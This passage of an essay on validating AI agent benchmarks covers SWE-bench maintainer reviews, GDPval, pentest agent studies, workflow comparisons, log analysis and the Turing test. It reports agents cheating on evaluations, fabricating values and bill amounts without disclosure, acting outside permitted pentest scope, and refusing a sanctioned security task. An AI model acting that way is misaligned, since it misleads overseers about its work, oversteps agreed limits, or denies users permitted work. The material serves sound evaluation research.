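In March 2026 METR published a review of this kind for SWE-bench Verified, which automatically grades patches (proposed code changes) with unit tests. METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email to find out whether maintainers would accept the patches that pass those tests. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

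The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, in Epoch AI's runs of the benchmark. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and the 31 that had failed served as a separate check on the grader. METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but they did not know which ones, or that their projects had already accepted those patches.

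METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time, so that maintainers could review it on GitHub as usual. The projects' automatic checks don't run on code that old, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents because they had not been asked to write any. Maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

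The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR took this as a measure of how noisy the reviewers' decisions were, and divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

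The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches fixed the bug, but their code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem. The style complaints suggest that the tests leave out part of what maintainers want. The other two reasons are more damaging to the benchmark, because the tests are meant to catch those failures.

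The mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more test-passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had only a slightly higher acceptance rate than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on quality in cases where 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

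The choice of grader greatly affects time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. Neither figure is precise, because SWE-bench tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths, but METR considers the large gap between them reliable.

METR is much less sure that the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap also varies by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either the project's higher standards or that maintainer's.

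METR says it is not claiming that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, while human developers usually revise their work after review. The study therefore compared agents' first submissions with the final, merged versions of human patches. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. It concludes that a benchmark score of 60% shouldn't be read as meaning that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues in a form the project would accept.

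### Testing the adjustment

The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its standard error is about 6.8 percentage points (the square root of 0.68 × 0.32 / 47), which gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

METR's two gaps, 34.9 points before adjustment and 24.2 after, imply that on average the tests passed about 58% of the agents' attempts and the maintainers accepted about 23%. The table shows how METR's results would change if the true acceptance rate for human patches were at either end of the interval.

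| Acceptance rate for human patches | An agent's 34% becomes | Average gap between tests and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 62% | 16 points |
| 68% | 50% | 24 points |
| 81% | 42% | 30 points |

The gap is substantial in every row. METR's summary that maintainers would reject "roughly half" of the test-passing patches is less well supported, because the same arithmetic puts the share at about 42%, with a range of 28% to 51% across the table.

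Dividing by 68% also makes assumptions about the kind of mistakes reviewers make. Suppose a share *q* of the patches is good. Reviewers accept a good patch with probability *s* and a bad one with probability *f*. The acceptance rate is then

*r* = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*

and solving for the share of good patches gives

*q* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

METR's division assumes that *f* is zero, meaning that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. They accepted about 39% of the agents' test-passing patches, which becomes 58% after dividing by 0.68. If they also accept one bad patch in ten, the estimate falls to (0.39 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 50%, so assuming that *f* is zero favors the agents.

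The adjustment also assumes that every human patch was good. Some may not have been, at least by current standards, and maintainers would have been right to reject those. In that case, *s* is higher than 68% and the adjusted scores are too high.

Another assumption is that reviewers are equally strict with good patches from humans and agents. METR doesn't claim that the blinding was perfect. A maintainer might remember a human patch that is already in the project, or recognise an AI's habits in the code. Recognising the old patches would raise the human acceptance rate. METR would then divide by too large a number, making the agents look worse than they are.

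METR has a second measure that depends less on the adjustment. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there, so the correction is smaller. On this measure, the gap is 23.8 points before adjusting for the human rate and about 18 after. It seems safe to conclude that the tests were substantially more lenient than the maintainers, by something like 15 to 30 points for these models.

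### Good patches that fail the tests

The tests can reject valid patches as well as pass bad ones. METR's main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) on which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave a very different impression of the same tests. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called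 `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A solution that gives the function another name fails with an import error.

Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description doesn't mention. For example, one task came from a change to the mathematics library sympy that fixed three bugs. The description covers only one of them but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

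The two results can both be right, because METR and OpenAI counted different things in different samples. OpenAI selected problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, so problems with faulty tests would be overrepresented. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, were not randomly selected, and covered only three projects. OpenAI also judged problems rather than individual patches, as METR did. A test that would reject some correct solutions may still correctly reject the particular patch a maintainer is reviewing.

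METR's sample is also small. One issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. If maintainers would accept 19% of all failing patches, METR's main result would still hold, but the adjusted gap would halve from 24 points to about 12.

Faulty tests matter more for stronger models. OpenAI's 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed roughly two thirds of METR's tasks, so faulty tests could explain only a minority of its failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about a third, so faulty tests could explain up to half of its failures if they are as common in METR's three projects as in the whole benchmark.

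When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, three engineers independently reviewed every problem to remove faults like these. Such faults may be easy to miss when the reviewer can see the solution. A competent programmer who tried the `get_annotation` task from the description alone would probably have failed it, and that surprising failure would have been a good reason to check the tests.

Some models passed faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of tasks or their official fixes from memory. Blind review doesn't protect against this, because a maintainer would presumably approve a patch copied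 from the project's own history and couldn't tell from the code whether the agent had worked it out.

### Professional work in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) grades work mainly by blind review. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, journalism and property sales. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task comes with a human-made deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The 220 tasks that OpenAI has published took a professional almost seven hours each on average.

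For these 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did each task three times, and three experts graded every result, which gave nine comparisons per task for each model. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the experts judged the model's work as good as or better than the professional's.

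Because ties count in the model's favor, a score of 50% is slightly below parity. If experts call a fraction *t* of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, the model scores (1 + *t*)/2. With 20% ties, a model as good as the professionals would score 60%.

In the 2025 paper, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 47.6%. The blinding was again imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the files but didn't change the style, so experts might have recognized OpenAI's models by their dashes or Claude by its use of the first person. Grok's output sometimes included its own name.

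The experts often disagreed with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and define the agreement between two experts as

*A* = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

averaged over pairs of verdicts on the same deliverable. The result was 71%. Two experts who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time, or 56% if they picked at random among the three verdicts, so 71% is well short of a shared standard. Agreement was higher for weak models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. It therefore tends to fall as models approach human quality, where the benchmark most needs it.

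Reviewer noise has a different effect here than in METR's study, because random mistakes in a choice between two pieces of work pull the result toward 50%. If every expert picked the wrong deliverable 18% of the time, ignoring ties, two experts would agree about 70% of the time. A model whose work is better on 30% of tasks would then win 0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.18, or 37%, of comparisons. Dividing such a score by a human acceptance rate would make no sense. The noise makes weak models look better relative to professionals than they are, and would make a model that is well ahead look worse.

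Other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost. In about half of their ratings, they judged the model's work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In another 29%, they judged it bad or worse, including about 3% where it would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. They preferred the model's work in the remaining 23%. Nobody re-examined GPT-5's wins, some of which would presumably have turned into losses, so these reversals aren't evidence that its score was too low.

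Experts' preferences also combine several qualities. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating accurately but lost mainly on formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling it to inspect its files before submitting removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. A client would object to black squares too, so formatting is arguably part of professional competence, but it means that some of the difference between models on GDPval doesn't reflect legal or financial judgment.

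The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. The prompt explains everything at the start, and OpenAI notes that allowing only one attempt leaves out cases where a model would need to build up context or improve its work over several drafts. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, removing hints such as where to find the data.

For the same reason, a win rate is a poor guide to time saved. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals. But a professional needed 109 minutes on average to check a deliverable, and would have to do the task themselves whenever the model's version wasn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that, at GPT-5's 39% win rate, professionals who try the model once first would finish only 1.12 times faster.

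Scores have since risen substantially. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the best models now usually match or beat an experienced professional on well-specified tasks of this kind. The announcement doesn't say whether experts or an automated grader made the comparisons, which could matter. The 2025 paper's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other, but it did worse on strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own answers.

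Some later reports no longer compare models with human professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) replaces the share of wins and ties with Elo ratings on a variant called GDPval-AA, in which Claude Fable 5 has 1,760 points and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748. Elo ratings rank models well, but they don't show how a model compares with a professional unless professionals' work is rated on the same scale. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval result, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

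Other researchers keep the human deliverable but replace the human judge with a model. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to make the blind comparison with the expert's work. In a consistency check, Gemini and two other models gave identical verdicts 72% to 77% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with the 71% agreement between experts in GDPval, because GDPval's formula gives half credit when one expert calls a tie. The models could also agree because they share preferences that experts don't have.

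### Ratings from the people using the agent

Maintainers and GDPval's experts judge finished work on tasks that somebody else chose. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Chen, Malhotra and colleagues asked people to rate a coding agent on their own work. About 15,000 people used the open-source agent OpenHands in more than 36,000 sessions, and could give it one to five stars after each stretch of work. The researchers randomly assigned a model to each conversation and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The study had no human work for comparison, so its ratings can be used to test whether benchmark scores predict user satisfaction, but not whether agents match people.

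Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4. Yet GPT-5 had scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding-related benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues sorted the sessions by the benchmark they most resembled, users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven task types. The largest reversal was in writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on the benchmark but about 18% behind in the ratings. GPT-5 led in both the ratings and the benchmark on fixing bugs in existing code, the kind of work SWE-bench covers.

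Users' behavior was consistent with their ratings. In sessions with GPT-5, they sent 32% fewer messages and pushed code to their projects 16% less often, which Chen and colleagues interpret as users giving up.

The paper also correlates changes in ratings with changes in benchmark scores across the seven task types. The correlation was 0.66 for the two Claude models. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 it was negative, at −0.18 in the results table and −0.11 in the text. But the seven pairs of differences in that table give a correlation of about +0.30, which drops to about −0.35 without the task of repairing automated build checks. With only seven data points, removing one task can change the sign, so the "anti-correlation" in the paper's abstract deserves little weight.

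The comparisons for single types of task are also noisy, since some use as few as 35 ratings. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and those who gave ratings tended to send more messages than those who didn't. The overall preference for Claude Sonnet 4 is statistically significant and doesn't depend on how the sessions were sorted. It is good evidence that a model can lead on most coding benchmarks and still leave its users less satisfied.

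## How people and agents work on the same real tasks

Blind reviewers see only the finished work. Watching how someone produced it gives different evidence, because two test takers can reach the same result using different abilities. For example, two agents asked to fix a bug might both pass the tests, one by correcting the cause and the other by adding special cases for the exact inputs the tests use. Only the first agent's score reflects an ability to fix bugs.

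Psychologists use the term response-process evidence for evidence about how test takers arrive at their answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which applies validity theory to research on LLMs, lists it among five sources of evidence about what a score means, along with the content of the tasks, the pattern of the answers, correlations with other measures, and the consequences of using the scores. Test developers can often take the process for granted with people. For example, an accountant who reports the total of a ledger has almost certainly read it, but somebody has to check whether an agent has.

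### Security testing on a live network

In penetration testing, an organisation invites testers to look for weaknesses in its computer systems so that it can repair them. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several agents test a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in daily use. The agents were six existing ones and two versions of ARTEMIS, a system the researchers built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents, and a separate module checks each finding before submission.

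Each professional received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours over four days. The agents used the same kind of virtual machine as the people. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten. A researcher watched every agent run and could stop it.

Each finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for technical complexity:

complexity = *D* + *E* if the tester demonstrated the weakness, or *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only confirmed that it was there

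*D* is how hard the weakness is to detect and *E* is how hard it is to exploit. If both are 5, a critical weakness earns 18 points with a demonstration and 12 without one. The table shows selected results from the 15 ranked participants.

| Rank | Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
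| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second with nine valid findings. Codex outscored two professionals, but neither version of CyAgent outscored any. The other three existing agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled early.

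ARTEMIS's second place depends on the weights in the scoring formula. If severity counted double, a professional with 13 valid findings would beat it by 0.6 points. The formula also does not penalize false reports. Five of the 11 reports from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were false, yet it finished 0.2 points ahead of a professional whose four reports were all correct. A client who has to investigate every report might well rank the professional higher.

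People and ARTEMIS followed a similar cycle of scanning, choosing a target, probing it and starting again. ARTEMIS could run up to eight sub-agents to pursue several leads at once, whereas one professional noted a weakness and never went back to it. The best professionals got more out of each discovery by looking for where it led, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on.

The clearest differences came from the interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical weakness that required using a graphical program. ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, missed it and reported lesser faults on the same machine. It also mistook failed logins for successful ones, an error that a person looking at the login screen would be unlikely to make. Text commands were an advantage on an older server whose page modern browsers would not open. The professionals gave up on it, but both versions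 of ARTEMIS found the weakness there. Six professionals had found the same weakness on a newer server, so they evidently knew how to recognise it. The difference in results on the older server is therefore an example of differential item functioning caused by the interface.

Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that it had missed but people had found. With the hints, it found each of them at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising weaknesses than carrying out the technical work, though recognising them is arguably most of a tester's job.

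### Contained exercises and small panels

Many security benchmarks use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the test taker must find a hidden string in a small, prepared system. On Cybench, a set of 40 such exercises, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference of about one exercise. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and outscored five professionals, but it scored 19.4 points in CyAgent and outscored none.

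A Cybench exercise has one target and one right answer, so it doesn't test whether an agent can choose among thousands of machines or keep track of ten hours of work. A wrong answer fails, so the exercise also can't show how often an agent would send a client false alarms. Cybench may be a fair test of the technical steps, but it leaves out these other parts of a penetration tester's job. Lin and colleagues ran each system on the network only once, so the size of the gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent is uncertain.

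The human ranking is uncertain too. If ARTEMIS were only as good as a typical professional from this pool, and its results varied as much as theirs, it would still outscore at least nine of the ten about 18% of the time (2 chances in 11). With two such versions in the study, at least one would do so about 32% of the time. "Outperformed nine of ten professionals" is therefore weak evidence that ARTEMIS is better than most professionals.

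Ten people are also too few to show how many weaknesses everyone missed. The professionals made 69 valid reports of 49 different weaknesses, most of which were each reported by only one or two people. Another ten people would probably have produced a quite different list. The winner had also studied the network before the official start. Real tests usually last one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about this test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

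In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 testers identical copies of a simulated network for eight hours. They paired the testers by experience and gave one tester in each pair, chosen at random, access to an LLM agent. The same agent working alone scored 76, nearly three times the unaided testers' average of 26.75, but the best unaided tester scored 158.

The agent earned all its points in the outer part of the network and never reached the internal part. Three of the 20 unaided testers reached it, as did 13 of the 20 who had the agent's help. The agent also took 73 actions outside the permitted area, while the unaided testers took eight in total. Its high score is accurate as a count of weaknesses weighted by severity, but badly misleading as a measure of how well it can test a whole network within agreed limits. This was a single run of one inexpensive model, so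 it is better evidence about the scoring than about what agents can do.

### Office work, step by step

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared methods more systematically. They hired three qualified freelancers for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and recorded the 48 people's mouse clicks, keystrokes and screens. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

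A recording of a person's work contained 5,831 actions on average, far too many to compare directly. Wang and colleagues cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose and gave each step a short description, such as "apply formatting to data sheet". To compare two workflows, a model matched their steps and the researchers corrected the matches. The main measures are the share of steps that match and the share of matched steps that come in the same order.

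People and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of those were in the same order. Agents wrote programs for almost everything, including slides and logos, while people mostly used graphical software such as Excel and PowerPoint. Agreement was much lower one level down in the hierarchy of steps, where agents' steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who also wrote programs and only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't.

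Even the 83% probably overstates the similarity. Some agents couldn't read scanned bills, so they made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method often describes such a step using the instruction's wording, for example as extracting data from receipts. A person who read the receipts and an agent that made up the amounts would then appear to have taken the same step.

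Agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39 per task, depending on the model, compared with $24.79 for a freelancer. Agents also took 96.4% fewer actions, but this means little because one agent action can type a whole file. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the gap in success rates is a poor guide to current agents. Current agents may still work by writing programs, because this suits systems that produce text.

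The freelancers could use any tools, and about a quarter of their workflows involved AI. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it, and their workflows changed little. Those who gave AI the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and repair the results. Their workflows matched those of unaided people by only 40.3%, which was less than the agents' workflows did, while unaided people's workflows matched each other by 84.0%.

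### What the logs contain

An agent's log records every command and page, so evaluators can search it for shortcuts, or unintended routes to success, without recording any people. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper behind Princeton HAL, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They used a language model to search 2,184 logs from four of the benchmarks for shortcuts and other behaviours. When they checked samples of its flags by hand, 87% to 100% were correct. Those samples covered behaviours such as breaking instructions, so the reliability of the shortcut flags is less clear, and nobody measured how many cases the search missed.

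AssistantBench questions require searching the web, and in eight runs the agent came across the benchmark's answer in either the published dataset or a research paper. On CORE-Bench, where the task is to reproduce a study by running its code, one agent couldn't get the code to work and wrote made-up values into it. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the agent supplied with τ-bench had real test items among its worked examples, and they discarded its results after spending about $1,000 on them.

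The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own logs in the same way. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 0.3% of its Cybench runs succeeded through cheating, such as finding a published solution online. The figure was 4.8% on an internal set of tasks about known software flaws, mostly because agents produced the required effect without using the intended flaw. These rates are too low to change most rankings, but they come from models that are now old. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five frontier models it tested tried prohibited or unintended routes on security tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reviews its transcripts by hand so that such runs don't raise its published scores.

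An agent that finds an answer may not use it. In two of the three AssistantBench cases that Kapoor and colleagues describe in detail, the agent carried on without the answer. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, developed a test of whether agents use the answers they find. They ran agents on the same questions under three conditions: with only the permitted sources, with an added source that stated the correct answer, and with an identical source that stated a wrong one. Agents that ignored the added source would score the same in the last two conditions, but scores were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one.

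When Luo and Peng split the answer between two sources, the correct version still scored 11.8 to 14.6 points higher. But a detector that looked for one page containing both the question and the answer did worse than chance at spotting these runs, so searching logs for such a page will miss some agents that combine information from several places. Luo and Peng tested small models from 2024, and stronger models would presumably be better at combining sources.

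### Behavioural tests

In the position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) also recommend changing the task and observing how agents respond. They argue that researchers should study agents as they study people and animals, because a score can't distinguish between strategies that lead to the same result (equifinality). In one of their examples, one customer-service agent gets good ratings by listening to complaints and another by refunding everyone immediately.

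Let *M* be the benchmark score and φ the property of interest, such as the agent's strategy. If two agents A and B have

*M*(A) = *M*(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

then the score doesn't identify the property. A behavioural test is another measure, taken from what the agents do, that differs whenever φ differs. For the customer-service agents, one could vary the difficulty of the complaint and see whether the length of the conversation changes. In an earlier study, Cherep and colleagues altered the prices, ratings and prompts on shopping websites while agents used them. The agents' choices shifted far more than people's did in response to every change.

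They don't want to replace ordinary benchmarks, which they think work well when the score identifies the property. They argue that an agent's strategy is often the best guide to the results it will get in new conditions, which is their answer to critics who would say that only results matter.

As written, their definition is too easy to satisfy. A log of everything an agent did would differ between almost any two agents, so it would count as a behavioural test for nearly any property. A useful test must also give the same result for agents that share the property but differ in other ways. Otherwise, any agent that used an unusual method would be marked as lacking an ability.

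### Alternative methods and shortcuts

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls that mistake "mechanistic chauvinism". A model that learns a general procedure for addition can add, even if people use a different procedure. On this view, the procedure has to be robust and general, but it doesn't have to resemble the one people use. Likewise, a spreadsheet made with Python can be as good as one made in Excel, so the 83% and 7.1% in Wang and colleagues' study aren't evidence for or against the agents' ability.

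Another part of the answer comes from CAISI, which treats information as contamination if it goes beyond what was intended and would be unavailable in the real situation the test imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug can't look up the future fix. Together, the two parts give a workable rule. A method is a legitimate alternative if it uses only information and actions that would be available and permitted in the real situation, and keeps working when the task changes in ways the claimed ability should handle.

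| Method | Available and permitted? | Works when the task changes? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using text commands when a browser fails | Yes | Yes | Alternative |
| Copying the benchmark's published answer | No | No | Shortcut |
| Inventing amounts for unreadable bills | No | No | Shortcut |
| Doing nothing on τ-bench's refusal tasks | Yes | No, it also ignores valid requests | Shortcut |
| Replacing a client's files with public copies | Usually | Only if the files are public | Depends on the claim |

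The last row is a real case from Wang and colleagues' study, in which an agent had trouble reading the company reports it was given, so it searched online for the same kind of reports. This may be acceptable if the claim is that the agent can write about public companies. But if the claim is that it can work from a client's documents, the agent has avoided the task, and a version with private documents would show this. Web searches in general should be judged with the same care. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that on the live web, looking things up is part of the ability being tested.

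## The conversational Turing test as a criterion

In the Turing test, the judge decides only which of two parties seems human, so an agent gets no credit for doing a task well in a way that no person would. Ma and colleagues modelled their check of agent evaluations on this test, so it matters what passing the test is evidence of.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and proposed replacing it with one about a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. Later in the paper, the machine's opponent is a man.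 In the version most researchers now use, the interrogator has to pick out the human.

The test's standard is a human baseline, which is how often interrogators go wrong when both players are people. Turing set no fixed pass mark. The often-quoted 30% comes from his prediction that, in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

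Turing saw that the game might be too hard for machines. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail because it thinks very differently from a person. Turing called this objection very strong but said it need not trouble us if a machine does play well. His answer covers only machines that pass, so we can conclude very little from a machine's failure.

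### Definition or evidence

On one reading, "intelligent" just means able to pass the test. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), points out that this definition makes the test infallible. It would be absurd to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed had failed for some irrelevant reason. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* calls this the orthodox reading and rejects it, partly because Turing never offered the game as a definition. His concession that machines might think differently from people also fits badly with a definition.

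*An analysis of the Turing test* (Moor, 1976) instead treats a pass as "a source of good inductive evidence" (quoted in Shieber, 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). Such evidence can mislead, and later evidence can outweigh it. Cronbach and Meehl treat any single finding about a test the same way.

If a pass is evidence, its strength depends on a ratio:

P(pass | has the ability) / P(pass | lacks the ability)

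If an unintelligent machine is about as likely to pass the Turing test as an intelligent one, a pass is little evidence of intelligence. Block's best-known objection is that something with no intelligence could pass. The psychologist Robert French argues that an intelligent machine would fail.

### Stored answers

Block imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type at any point in an hour's conversation. In Shieber's account, the replies are the ones a fictional Aunt Bertha would have given, and the machine only looks up the next one. It would reliably pass any test of up to an hour, but it is no more intelligent than a teleprinter that transmits a person's replies. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

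Shieber accepts that this machine is logically possible but replies that nobody could build it. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible ways to fill *n* characters. Shieber generously estimates that the accessible universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. Since 2⁶⁷⁰ is larger than that, the table would be too big for the universe to store once conversations reached about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech.

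For a real model the limit is far lower. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which appears in the main experiment below, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. That is less than 2⁴³, so a table of that size couldn't hold even a one-bit reply to every plausible opening of 43 characters. Such a model therefore doesn't get through a five-minute chat by Block's method.

Shieber also argues that a moderate number of tests can establish a general capacity. Suppose a judge draws *k* questions at random from all possible questions. If a system can answer fewer than half of all possible questions sensibly, the probability that it answers 75% of the sample sensibly is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions.

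The weak point is the phrase "at random", because real judges tend to ask the same few things, and prepared answers to common questions need very little storage. Block describes a program of this kind, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It searches the user's input for keywords, which are ranked. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, "father" outranks "everybody", so the program responds with a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Block notes that ELIZA fooled people in short conversations, but rarely for long if they set out to probe it.

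### Human experience

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) accepts that a machine that passed would be intelligent. The difficulty is that passing would also require human-like experience. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) argues that judges can ask "subcognitive" questions, which probe the associations people form over a lifetime without noticing. A judge might ask how well an invented word would suit a teddy bear. People who grew up in similar surroundings would tend to agree, and a computer without that experience would be identifiable from its answers. French thinks such questions could even reveal differences in the candidates' bodies.

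French compares the Turing test to a test for flight on a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. If the islanders counted something as flying only when they couldn't tell it from a seagull, a helicopter would fail the test.

The best reply is that a computer may not need to live a human life if it can learn from what people write. Peter Turney argued this in 2001 with a program that answered subcognitive questions by counting how often words appear together on 350 million web pages. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, found that the program failed on even simple questions because it couldn't handle relations and context. LLMs learn much more from text than how often words appear together, so Turney's idea now looks stronger than his program made it seem. But it only answers the claim that machines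 can't pass the test, not the objection that a helicopter can fly perfectly well and still fail.

### The three-party study

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat with a person and a machine at once on a split screen. After up to five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran the study on 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and then on 158 paid online workers, for a total of 1,023 games. Each participant was the judge in four rounds and the human witness in four.

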